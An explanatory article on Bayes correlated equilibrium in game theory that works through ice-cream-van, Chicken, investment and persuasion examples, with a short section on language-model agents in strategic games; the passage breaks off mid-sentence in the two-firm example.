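# Bayes correlated equilibrium: predicting behaviour in games when the players' information is unknown

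## Games in which the players' information is unknown

Bayes correlated equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. It is used to predict behaviour when an outsider may know who the players are, what they can do and what they stand to gain, but not what they know. For example, one bidder for an oil field may have read a geologist's report, and a rival may or may not suspect this. An ordinary equilibrium prediction requires specifying what each player knows, including what they know about each other's information. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, the economists Bergemann and Morris (2013) instead worked out what players could do in equilibrium across all the information they might have. Predictions that hold in every case don't depend on assumptions about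 the players' information.

### Two vans and a beach

Ana and Ben each own an ice-cream van, and each must decide tonight, without consulting the other, whether to drive to the same beach tomorrow. The day will be hot or wet, with equal chances. The profits, the same for both of them, are these:

| | The other van stays home | The other van goes |
|---|---|---|
| Going on a hot day | 4 | 1 |
| Going on a wet day | −2 | −3 |
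| Staying home | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the weather is the *payoff state*, the uncertain fact that the players' payoffs depend on. The *basic game* consists of the players, their actions, their payoffs in each payoff state and the prior probabilities of those states (here, one half each). The *information structure* covers who has looked at a forecast, which the basic game leaves out. It consists of the private signals the players may receive and the probability of each combination of signals in each payoff state.

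In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) define the basic game as a set of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i, a set Θ of payoff states, and a prior ψ over Θ. The information structure is a set of possible signals Tᵢ for each player and a rule π that gives the probability of each combination of signals in each state. The basic game and the information structure are both needed to define a game that can be solved.

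The second part matters because the same two vans can behave differently under different forecasts. With no forecast, a van alone at the beach makes an average profit of 1, while two vans average −1 each. In equilibrium, either one seller goes and the other stays home, with either seller in either role, or each tosses a coin to decide. If both sellers have seen a perfect forecast, both go when it is hot and both stay home when it is wet, because that choice is best on each kind of day whatever the other seller does.

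Now suppose that only Ana has seen the forecast, and that Ben knows she has. Ana goes exactly when it will be hot. Ben stays home, because if he went, he would share the beach on hot days and have it to himself on wet ones, for an average payoff of −½.

In this last case, Ben knows exactly as much about the weather as he did with no forecast. The only thing that has changed for him is his belief about what Ana knows, yet he can no longer be alone at the beach in equilibrium, as he could with no forecast. Beliefs about other players' beliefs, beliefs about their beliefs about beliefs, and so on, are called *higher-order beliefs*.

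### Types and the common prior

Suppose Ben doesn't know whether Ana has seen the forecast, and let q be the probability that she has. Ana now has three possible *types*: she has read "hot", read "wet", or read nothing. A type is the private signal a player has received, and it fixes that player's beliefs. Ben has only one type. A strategy assigns an action to each type, and a *Bayes Nash equilibrium* is a strategy for each player such that no player, whatever their type, can gain by changing their action.

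There is still an equilibrium in which Ben goes if q is at most two thirds. In it, Ana goes if she has read "hot" and stays home if she has read "wet". If she has read nothing, she also stays home, because going would average −1 with Ben at the beach. Ben's expected payoff from going is then −½ with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, which averages 1 − 1.5q. This is negative when q is above two thirds, and Ben then stays home in every equilibrium.

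In general, write s for the players' strategies. The condition for type tᵢ is that the sum

Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) [uᵢ(s(t), θ) − uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ)],

taken over payoff states θ and the other players' types t₋ᵢ, is at least zero for every alternative action a′. It is the calculation Ben just did, with more terms.

Suppose Ana has seen no forecast one evening. She knows she hasn't, but her decision still depends on what Ben thinks she might know. She can count on having the beach to herself if q is 0.7, but not if it is 0.6. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, makes the general point that players have to consider signals they did not get, because the others don't know which signal they got.

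John Harsanyi introduced types to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers two firms, A and B, that compete on price and are unsure of each other's costs. A's price depends on what A expects B's costs to be, on what A thinks B expects A's costs to be, on what A thinks B thinks A expects B's costs to be, and so on without end. Each layer after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions in the layer below, and the full hierarchy is too complicated to work with.

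Harsanyi solved this problem by imagining a lottery, held before the game starts, that draws each firm's costs and how much each firm learns about the other. Everyone knows the odds, but each firm sees only its own part of the draw. The firms still have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on, but nobody has to write these down, because a firm's type together with the odds implies all of them. In the beach game, the single number q was enough to specify them.

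The analysis requires a *common prior*, which means that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only through the signals they receive. Aumann defends this assumption by distinguishing probabilities from tastes. People often ask experts for probabilities, but nobody can sensibly ask an expert what to like. He argues that two people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing about probabilities.

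He also shows what goes wrong without a common prior. In one of his zero-sum games, the only equilibrium with a common prior gives one player 1 at the other's expense. Without a common prior, there is an equilibrium in which both players expect to win 3, because each is convinced that the combinations favourable to them come up two times in three. Almost anything can happen when players can disagree like this. Theorists therefore keep the common prior partly for convenience, since they can predict little without it, but that is no evidence that real players have one.

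### Signals in a game of Chicken

Set payoff uncertainty aside for a moment. Even when everybody knows all the payoffs, players may have private information about what the others are likely to do, and Aumann had shown in 1974 that this changes what can happen. His 1987 paper illustrates it with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either yields or dares. The row driver's payoff comes first:

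| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player and possibly random, in which each player's choice is best given the others' choices. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability two thirds and gets an average payoff of 4⅔.

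A *mediator* is an imaginary adviser who recommends an action to each driver. In this example, the mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both yield, only the row driver dares, or only the column driver dares. The mediator then tells each driver only their own recommended action.

If the row driver hears "yield", the column driver is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Yielding gives the row driver ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and daring gives ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, so the row driver obeys. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Since neither driver gains by disobeying, this is a *correlated equilibrium*. Each driver gets 5 on average, which is more than any mixture of the three Nash equilibria can give both drivers.

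The mediator is only a device for calculation. The drivers might be reacting to a traffic light, or to a memory of last week. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain that any private signal can be replaced with the action it leads to. If daring was best after each of several signals, it is still best for a driver who knows only that one of them arrived. So any outcome that private signals could produce can also be produced by recommendations that players would obey. Aumann's 1987 theorem, which involves no mediator, shows that players' behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium if they share a common prior and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given their information.

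This lets an outsider put a limit on how often crashes happen without knowing anything about traffic lights. A driver who dares gains 1 over yielding if the other yields, and loses 2 if the other also dares. Daring is therefore worthwhile only if the other driver is at least twice as likely to yield as to dare. That holds for both drivers, so each of the two outcomes with a single daring driver must be at least twice as likely as a crash, and crashes can happen at most one time in five.

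### Assuming one information structure, or allowing for all

In the beach game, signals can provide information about the payoff state as well as about the other player, which makes predictions more fragile. Whether Ben can go at all depends on whether q is above or below two thirds. In Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989, a far subtler difference in higher-order beliefs overturns the outcome. An observer could record the weather and the vans on the beach every day for a year without seeing q because, as Bergemann and Morris point out, the information structure is in the players' minds and need not have any observable counterpart.

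One response is to assume an information structure. Economists often assume that each player receives two noisy signals of the payoff state, one private and one public, with normally distributed errors. This gives precise predictions, but it is hard to tell how much they depend on the basic game and how much on the assumed errors.

The other response is to look for predictions that hold under every information structure. One such prediction limits how often both vans can end up on a wet beach. Whatever the sellers know, neither can average less than zero in equilibrium, because each can always stay home. Together they make at most 4 on a hot day and lose 6 on a wet day when both turn up. If both turn up on a fraction f of wet days, then 4 − 6f cannot be negative, so f is at most two thirds.

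That limit is exact, because an unusual pattern of tips reaches it. On hot days, exactly one seller, chosen at random, gets a tip. On wet days, both sellers get a tip with probability 2/3, and otherwise neither does. A seller with a tip then has a 3/7 chance of being alone on a hot day and a 4/7 chance of having company on a wet day, so the expected payoff from going is zero, which is no worse than staying home. A seller without a tip does better at home.

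This approach cannot usefully answer some questions. Ben might go every day (if there are no forecasts and Ana stays home) or never, so an analyst who cares only about how often Ben goes has learned nothing and would need to find out something about the forecasts to do better. Bergemann and Morris also allow for this middle ground, in which the analyst knows that the players have certain information and may have more. They assume throughout that the players share a common prior and are in equilibrium. The exercise is practical because of their surprising finding that describing the outcomes under all information structures at once is often easier than solving the game under one. They do this by letting the imaginary mediator see the payoff state, which gives Bayes correlated equilibrium.

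### When the players are AI agents

An analyst may have an AI agent's full task description, its reward formula and a log of all its moves, and still not know what it believes about the other agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, found little research on whether AI systems have stable beliefs, let alone what higher-order beliefs they hold.

A small change in what agents are told about their opponent can change their behaviour considerably. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of language models play a game in which each could put up to 10 points a round into a shared pot. They told some models that the opponent was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was a copy of themselves. Contributions differed by as much as 4 points, although the rules and the points were the same. The effect was smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions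 and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, and the difference was statistically significant for only five or six of the nine combinations of prompts.

Asking agents what they know can be an unreliable way to learn what information they carry. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, asked three open-weight language models about hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy or cards. They also trained simple statistical models to predict the same facts from the language models' internal activations. In four of five comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than the language models' own answers.

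How much a player's uncertainty about its opponent matters depends on the game. In the repeated games studied in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that moved at random identified it correctly only 26% of the time but still chose the best action 87% of the time, because constant defection is a safe choice under that kind of uncertainty. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model misidentified its opponent in almost half the rounds, but learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly.

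## The definition and the theorem behind it

In a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), the mediator recommends actions as in the game of Chicken, but the odds of each combination may depend on the payoff state. In the beach game, the mediator could send both vans out on most hot days but few wet ones. This is a BCE if neither seller expects to gain by ignoring the advice.

### Consistency and obedience

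Suppose first that the analyst knows nothing about the players' information. A prediction is then an outcome ν, which gives the probability ν(a, θ) that the players choose actions a and the payoff state is θ. In *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Oyama (2023) requires a BCE to satisfy two conditions, consistency and obedience.

Consistency means that the outcome agrees with the prior:

Σ ν(a, θ) = ψ(θ) for every payoff state θ,

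where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. Half of all days are hot, so the probabilities of everything that can happen on a hot day must add up to one half. Recommendations can't change the weather.

Obedience means that, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ ν(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over a₋ᵢ and θ. The square bracket is what player i gains by obeying instead of switching to a′ᵢ, and ν is the probability of being in that situation. Strictly speaking, a player who has heard aᵢ should divide each of these probabilities by the total probability of hearing aᵢ. But that number is positive and the same in every term, so it makes no difference to whether the sum is negative.

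An outcome of the beach game consists of eight probabilities:

| | Neither goes | Only Ana goes | Only Ben goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day | H0 | HA | HB | H2 |
| Wet day | W0 | WA | WB | W2 |

Each row must add up to one half. With the profits from the beach game, Ana is willing to obey "go" if

4HA + H2 − 2WA − 3W2 ≥ 0,

and "stay" if

4H0 + HB − 2W0 − 3WB ≤ 0.

The left-hand side of the "stay" condition is what she would make by going anyway. Ben's two conditions are the same with A and B swapped. Any eight non-negative numbers that satisfy all these conditions form a BCE.

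If the analyst knows that the players have certain information, the mediator can use that as well. A *decision rule* σ gives the probability σ(a | t, θ) of recommending the combination a when the players' types are t and the payoff state is θ. Obedience must now hold separately for every type tᵢ of every player:

Σ σ(a | t, θ) π(t | θ) ψ(θ) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the payoff states, the other players' types and the other players' recommended actions. As before, ψ(θ) is the prior probability of the state and π(t | θ) is the probability of the types in that state. Consistency needs no separate condition here because the prior is already in the formula. Bergemann and Morris define a BCE as any decision rule that satisfies these inequalities. If there is only one payoff state and the players have no types, this is Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

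### The equivalence theorem

BCE is defined this way because of the theorem that an outcome is a BCE if and only if it can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure. Oyama proves each direction in turn for players with no known information.

In an equilibrium under any information structure, every type of a player that chooses a given action expects it to do at least as well as any alternative. If we multiply each type's expected gain over an alternative by the probability that the player has that type and takes the action, and add up the results, the total cannot be negative. This inequality is exactly the obedience condition for that action. The outcome is also consistent with the prior, because the signals depend on the payoff state but do not alter it.

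For example, take the equilibrium in which Ana has seen the forecast with probability 0.5 and Ben goes. Ana stays home if she has read "wet" or nothing. The first case has probability 0.25 and she would lose 3 by going, which contributes −0.75 to the sum. The second has probability 0.5 and she would lose 1 on average, which contributes −0.5. The "stay" condition gives the same total, −1.25, for this outcome, in which HB is 0.25 and WB is 0.5, but it no longer shows which signal Ana had when she stayed home.

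For the other direction, any BCE ν can be used to build an information structure. Each player's possible signals are the names of that player's actions, and the combination of signals a arrives in state θ with probability ν(a, θ). If the other players take the actions their signals name, a player who receives the signal aᵢ faces the comparison in the obedience condition, so no other action is better than aᵢ. Following the signals is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and it produces ν. The tips that brought both vans to a wet beach two times in three were an information structure of this kind.

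Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove a version of the theorem for players who are known to have some information. These players may also receive private messages whose probabilities can depend on the payoff state and on everyone's types. The decision rules that can arise in equilibrium with some such messages are exactly the BCEs. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) applies this version to auctions, where bidders may have information the analyst is unaware of. *Information design in multi-stage games* extends the theorem to games with several rounds, using an equilibrium concept in which players must be willing to obey even after others have disobeyed.

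The theorem guarantees only that *some* equilibrium produces the outcome. The same signals may support other equilibria, so someone who sends them to bring about a particular outcome may get a different one.

### Finding the limits

In the obedience conditions, each unknown probability ν is multiplied by a known payoff, and the products are added up. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the probability that both vans go may be the product of two unknowns, Ana's probability of going and Ben's.

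This makes the set of BCEs convex, so any average of two BCEs is also a BCE. If two outcomes both give non-negative sums in the obedience conditions, then so does their average. For example, only Ana ever goes in one BCE, and only Ben in another. Their average is a BCE in which exactly one van goes each day, and it is equally likely to be Ana's or Ben's. Without signals, the sellers could not do this in equilibrium, because each would have to toss their own coin and both would turn up on one day in four.

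It also means that an analyst can search the set by linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. The sum could be the sellers' total profit, for example, or the number of visits to a wet beach. By the theorem, its highest value among BCEs is also the highest it can reach in any equilibrium under any information structure.

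How often can the beach be empty on a hot day? Adding Ana's "stay" condition to Ben's gives

8H0 + HA + HB ≤ 4W0 + 3(WA + WB).

The left-hand side is at least 8H0. The right-hand side is at most 2, because the wet-day probabilities add up to one half. H0 is therefore at most ¼, so the beach is empty on at most half of all hot days, whatever the sellers know.

This limit can be reached exactly. Suppose a local radio station announces hot weather on half of the hot days and otherwise says nothing. Both sellers go after an announcement. Without one, the chance of a hot day is one third, and a seller who went alone would make ⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 2 = 0 on average, so staying home is a best choice.

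The general way to prove limits of this kind is to add up the constraints in the right proportions. Every linear program has a *dual* program, whose solution is the set of weights on the constraints that gives the tightest limit. Here the weights were 1 on each seller's "stay" condition. The two-thirds limit on how often both vans go to a wet beach comes from adding the "go" conditions instead. Once a computer has found the weights, anyone can check the limit by hand.

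The program grows quickly with the number of players. With 30 vans, it has more than a billion unknowns for each kind of day, one for each combination of vans that go and stay. If the vans are interchangeable, swapping the sellers' names in any BCE gives another BCE. The set of BCEs is convex, so the average over all possible swaps is also a BCE, and it has the same distribution for the number of vans at the beach as the original. An analyst who cares only about that number therefore needs just 31 unknowns for each kind of day, one for each number of vans from 0 to 30.

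### Why the mediator can see the weather

The mediator can use tomorrow's weather, which nobody knows yet. Bergemann and Morris concede that this assumption would look contrived if the aim were to define an equilibrium concept from scratch. The theorem justifies it, because the mediator stands in for all the signals the players might receive, and signals can depend on facts that nobody knows. For example, a doctor can order a test without knowing what illness the patient has, and the result will still depend on the illness.

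If the sellers had no forecasts, a mediator who could not use the weather would have to treat hot and wet days alike. That would exclude the ordinary outcome in which both sellers have read a forecast and go only when it is hot.

The sellers' joint behaviour can depend on the weather even when neither seller learns anything about it. Suppose each of them finds a card under the door, which is equally likely to be red or green. The two cards always have different colours before a hot day and the same colour before a wet one. Ana learns nothing about the weather from her card, and she knows that Ben learns nothing from his. In one equilibrium, a seller goes to the beach with a green card and stays home with a red one. A seller with a green card will be alone if it is hot and share the beach if it is wet, for an average payoff of ½ × 4 − ½ × 3 = 0.5. A seller who went with a red card would share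 the beach on hot days and be alone on wet ones, and would lose 0.5 on average.

Signals like these are called *belief-invariant*. According to *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025), a decision rule has this property if each player learns nothing new about the payoff state or the other players' types from their own recommended action. The cards don't change the players' beliefs about the weather, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, but they still change what happens at the beach.

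### Forges's five definitions

Economists had extended correlated equilibrium to games with uncertain payoffs well before BCE. Françoise Forges compared the possibilities in a 1993 paper, *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*. They differ in what the mediator can use and in how players might try to take advantage:

| Definition | What the mediator can use | What players must not gain from |
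|---|---|---|
| Bayesian solution | Everyone's types | Disobeying |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | Everyone's types, but a recommendation must not tell a player anything about the others' types | Disobeying |
| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | No types; the mediator draws an action for every possible type in advance, and players see only the one for their actual type | Disobeying |
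| Communication equilibrium | The types that players report | Lying, disobeying, or both |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | No types; each player receives a full plan, with an action for every type | Departing from the plan |

The Bayesian solution is the most permissive of the five and includes every outcome that the others allow. Strategic form correlated equilibrium is restrictive because a player who sees the whole plan can learn from the advice meant for their other types.

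In all five, the mediator can use only information that the players already have between them. BCE removes this restriction, so it is weaker still, meaning that it allows more outcomes. If the players' types together determine the payoff state, a mediator who sees all the types also knows the state, so BCE is the same as the Bayesian solution.

Forges also asked which definition best captures Aumann's idea that correlated equilibrium expresses rational behaviour, and chose the agent normal form. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges 2006) re-examines some of the definitions because of a mistake in her earlier paper. Bergemann and Morris ask instead what can happen if players have more information than the analyst knows of, and the theorem shows which definition to use for that question.

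Some computer scientists use the name for something else. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) uses "Bayes correlated equilibria" as a collective name for several of Forges's definitions. Fujii studies games in which players share out resources, and compares total welfare in the worst equilibrium with the best possible total. If the players' types are independent, the worst communication equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible welfare, while the worst Bayesian solution can fall to 0.441 of it or lower. Fujii writes that most earlier studies of these ratios overlooked the distinction, so a guarantee for "Bayes correlated equilibria" may not apply to BCE as Bergemann and Morris define it.

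Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE), in which players compare the recommended behaviour only with committing to a fixed action, is similarly ambiguous. Some researchers apply this comparison to each type separately, but *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) averages it over all of a player's signals. In the auctions that paper studies, both versions allow the same combinations of values and bids when the analyst considers every information structure.

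### More information, fewer outcomes

So far, the analyst can't say anything about how often Ben goes to the beach. Now suppose the analyst learns that Ana always reads a perfect forecast. She then goes on every hot day and on no wet day, whatever else she learns. Ben may still have any information. If he goes on a fraction x of hot days and y of wet days, his "go" condition is ½x × 1 − ½y × 2 ≥ 0, so y is at most half of x. Ben therefore goes on at most three quarters of all days.

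Learning more about what the players know can only shrink the set of BCEs, because it adds obedience conditions. Ana might follow a piece of advice if she knew nothing, but ignore it after reading "wet". *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) uses this property to test hypotheses about what players know. For example, if Ben turned up on 80% of days over many years and the rest of the model is right, Ana could not have been reading a perfect forecast.

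In the 1950s, David Blackwell defined what it means for a single player to have "more" information. One source of information is at least as good as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Bergemann and Morris generalise this to several players with a condition called *individual sufficiency*. Suppose every player receives two signals, one from each of two information structures. The first structure is individually sufficient for the second if the two can be combined so that players who have seen their signal from the first would learn nothing more about the payoff state or the others' information from their signal in the second.

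They prove that one information structure is individually sufficient for another if and only if, in every basic game, the second allows every BCE outcome that the first allows.

The word "individually" matters here because the sellers could work out the weather exactly by comparing their red and green cards, but neither learns anything from one card alone. An analyst who discovers that the sellers have these cards still can't rule out any more outcomes, because the mediator can ignore the cards and make the same recommendations as before, and a seller's own card adds nothing to what the recommendation reveals.

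More information can also let players do new things, such as going only when it is hot. That effect is absent here because the mediator can already supply any useful information, so the set shrinks even in games where better-informed players would do better.

### The remaining assumptions

A BCE prediction still depends on the players' payoffs and on the prior. The beach can be empty on at most half of hot days, but that limit would rise to three quarters if a lone van lost 3 on a wet day instead of 2. With the original payoffs, it would fall to one third if 60% of days were hot. An analyst who is unsure of the payoffs can treat them as part of the payoff state, but then needs a prior over the possible payoffs.

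The definition also assumes that players choose the best action every time. Analysts can relax this by letting players pass up small gains. Suppose the sellers stay home whenever going would earn them no more than 0.2 on average. The beach can then be empty on up to 58% of hot days, compared with 50% before. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) applies this kind of tolerance to almost every situation a player might be in. The paper contrasts it with a much more permissive version, in which players may make mistakes of any size as long as the mistakes are rare.

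The framework also assumes that players get their information for free. A seller who had to pay for the tips about the wet beach would not buy them, because following a tip earns zero on average, the same as staying home. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) shows that when players choose how much information to acquire, outcomes must satisfy another condition in addition to obedience. The BCE limits still hold, but they may be looser than necessary.

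Equilibrium is a stronger assumption than rationality. It requires each player to be right about how the others respond to their signals. For example, Ben has to know that Ana stays home when she has seen no forecast. He might learn this over many summers, but he has no obvious way of knowing it on his first day. Learning also might not lead to equilibrium at all, especially for algorithms that start with no prior.

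### Dropping the common prior

Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, work out what is left if players need not share a common prior.

Belief-free rationalizability works by elimination. It starts with every action of every type and deletes an action if no belief could make it a best choice for that type. A belief may give weight to anything except payoff states or types that the player has ruled out and actions that are already deleted. The process repeats until there is nothing left to delete. The surviving actions are exactly those that players could take in some equilibrium after receiving extra signals, if each player may have their own opinion of what the signals mean.

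In the beach game, the method deletes nothing if the sellers have no forecasts, because going is best for a seller who is sure it will be hot and staying home is best for one who is sure it will be wet. Both vans could turn up on every wet day and neither on any hot day, so the limits of two thirds and one half no longer hold. The method ignores all the players' probabilities but still uses what they know to be impossible. If Ana is known to read a perfect forecast, it predicts that she goes exactly when it is hot, because she can rule out the other kind of weather.

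The loss is greatest when players bet against each other. Suppose Ana and Ben can agree that he pays her 10 if tomorrow is sunny and she pays him 10 if it rains, and that each pays a small fee for accepting, even if the other refuses. With a common prior, neither accepts in any BCE. Obedience requires that accepting earns each of them at least zero on average. But their payments to each other cancel out, so their combined average is negative if either ever accepts, because of the fees. Without a common prior, Ana could be sure of sun and Ben sure of rain, and they could bet every day.

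In other games, it matters more whether the extra signals can be about the payoff state. Bergemann and Morris classify four concepts by these two assumptions:

| | Signals may reveal something about the payoff state | Signals may only help players coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | BCE | Belief-invariant BCE |
| No common prior | Belief-free rationalizability | Interim correlated rationalizability |

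Suppose two firms can each invest 9 in a joint project. Each gets back 10 if conditions are good and both invest, and nothing otherwise. If signals can only help the firms coordinate, a firm invests only if it is at least 90% sure that conditions are good and the other firm will invest. The same threshold applies to the other firm, and so on through all their higher-order beliefs. This is true with or without a common prior. If signals can also reveal information about conditions, a firm that starts out pessimistic may receive news that changes its mind, and the predictions become much weaker, again with or without a common prior.

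Some predictions hold without a common prior, as long as players don't react too strongly to each other. Suppose three players each have a private target and choose an action equal to that target plus γ times the total amount by which they expect the other two to overshoot their targets. If γ is between −½ and ½, each player's action must equal their target, whatever the players believe about each other. If γ is between −1 and −½, this is still true with a common prior, but without one any action is possible.

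Giving up the common prior while keeping equilibrium isn't easy. Bergemann and Morris cite an argument by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that the kinds of learning that would lead players to equilibrium would also lead them to a common prior. Two sellers who have watched the same beach for twenty years probably agree on how often it rains and on how each of them behaves, but two who arrived yesterday may disagree about both.

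## One firm, then two, deciding whether to invest

A government wants a firm to invest, but the firm wants to invest only if the state is good. Bergemann and Morris use this example to show how much the obedience conditions allow. Investing earns the firm x = 0.55 in the good state and loses it 1 in the bad state. Staying out earns nothing, and the two states are equally likely.

### The triangle of possible outcomes

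Let g be the probability that the firm invests when the state is good, and b the probability that it invests when the state is bad. The firm is willing to obey "invest" if

½ × 0.55 × g − ½ × b ≥ 0,

which means that b can be at most 0.55g.

A second condition, for "stay out", holds whenever the first does. The firm's expected gains from investing after the two recommendations add up to its expected gain from always investing, which is ½ × 0.55 − ½ × 1 = −0.225. So if investing at least breaks even after "invest", it must lose money after "stay out".

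On a graph of g against b, the possible outcomes form a triangle. Each corner matches a different amount of information:

| What the firm learns | g | b | Overall chance of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A partly informative signal | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 |

In the last row, the firm hears "invest" in every good state and in 55% of bad states. When it hears "invest", the chance that the state is good is 1/1.55, or about 65%, which is just enough for it to break even. The firm invests more often than it would if it knew the state, but earns nothing on average.

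The rest of the triangle consists of mixtures of the corners. For example, a firm that learns the state half the time and otherwise learns nothing has g = 0.5 and b = 0.

An analyst who knows only the payoffs and the prior can conclude only that the firm invests between 0% and 77.5% of the time. The mix of good and bad investments is more predictable. Because b is at most 0.55g, at least about 65% of the firm's investments must be in good states. If the firm made 70 bad investments for every 100 good ones over many decisions, the analyst would have to conclude that the payoffs or the prior were wrong, or that the firm was not maximising its profit.

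### Persuading a judge

Economists call the one-player case *Bayesian persuasion*. The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result in full. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then turns up in 60% of cases, half of them involving guilty defendants,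 and the judge convicts in all of these cases despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This works because evidence that makes the judge more confident of innocence doesn't hurt the prosecutor, as the judge would have acquitted anyway. The best investigation therefore leaves the judge certain of innocence when acquitting and exactly undecided when convicting. Likewise, under the government's best signal, the firm stays out only when it is sure the state is bad, and it breaks even when it invests.

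Both results follow quickly from the fact that a decision-maker's average belief must equal the prior. The judge's prior is 0.3, so the judge's belief can reach the required 0.5 in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. The firm starts at 0.5 and needs to reach 1/1.55, so it can invest in at most 0.5 × 1.55 = 77.5% of cases. This method is much harder to use with several players because we must also track their beliefs about each other, which the obedience conditions don't require.

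The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before seeing the result, and can't hide the result afterwards. Otherwise, the prosecutor would claim to have incriminating evidence in every case, and the judge would learn nothing. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) retells the story with a regulator who designs a stress test to discourage a depositor from withdrawing money from a bank. The best test for this purpose passes every solvent bank and some insolvent ones. But the depositor will trust a pass only if they believe the regulator sticks to the design.

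### When the firm has a signal of its own

Now suppose the firm has done market research whose result is either "promising" or "unpromising" and is correct with probability q in each state. The analyst knows this, but the firm may have other information too. How rarely could the firm invest in the good state?

After a promising result, the state is good with probability q. Let h be the probability that the firm then invests if the state is good. To find the lowest possible h, suppose that the firm never invests in the bad state, since this makes "stay out" as convincing as possible. The firm obeys "stay out" after a promising result if

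q × (1 − h) × x ≤ 1 − q.

The left-hand side is the profit it expects to miss in the good state, and the right-hand side is the loss it expects to avoid in the bad one. So h must be at least 1 − (1 − q)/(qx). Promising results arrive in a fraction q of good states, and after an unpromising result the firm might never invest. The lower limit on g is therefore q times the lower limit on h:

g ≥ q − (1 − q)/x.

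With x = 0.55, this is about 0.44 if the research is right 80% of the time and about 0.72 if it is right 90% of the time.

The research also reduces how often the firm can invest in the bad state. In that state, the results are misleadingly promising with probability 1 − q, and the firm might invest every time they are. After an unpromising result, the state is good with probability only 1 − q, so a recommendation to invest must be more reliable for the firm to follow it. Investment after unpromising results therefore adds at most (1 − q)x to b, for a maximum total of (1 − q)(1 + x).

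| Accuracy of the research (q) | Lowest g | Highest b | Overall chance of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 to 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 8% to 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 22% to 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 36% to 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first row shows that research with 60% accuracy doesn't rule anything out. Even after a promising result, investing would return 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.07 on average, so the firm would stay out whatever the research showed. Never investing is therefore still possible.

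The upper limit on b also stays the same, because the mediator can take the research into account. The firm is easier to persuade after a promising result, so the mediator can recommend investing in up to 82.5% of bad states, compared with about 36.7% after an unpromising result. In the bad state, 40% of results are promising and 60% are unpromising, so the average limit is 0.4 × 0.825 + 0.6 × 0.367 = 0.55, as before.

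The research narrows the predictions only when a promising result would make the firm invest without further advice, which requires q to be above 1/(1 + x), or about 0.645. An analyst may therefore have to learn quite a lot about what a firm knows before the set of BCEs shrinks.

### A second firm

Suppose there are two such firms, with no research of their own, and each earns an extra amount e if both invest. If e is positive, perhaps because the firms can share suppliers, their investments are *strategic complements*, meaning that each firm has more reason to invest if the other does. If e is negative, perhaps because they compete for customers, the investments are *strategic substitutes*. The government wants as much total investment as possible and doesn't care which firm it comes from.

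It can get both firms to invest whenever the state is good. Let b be the probability that each firm invests in the bad state, as before, and r the probability that they both do. A firm obeys "invest" if

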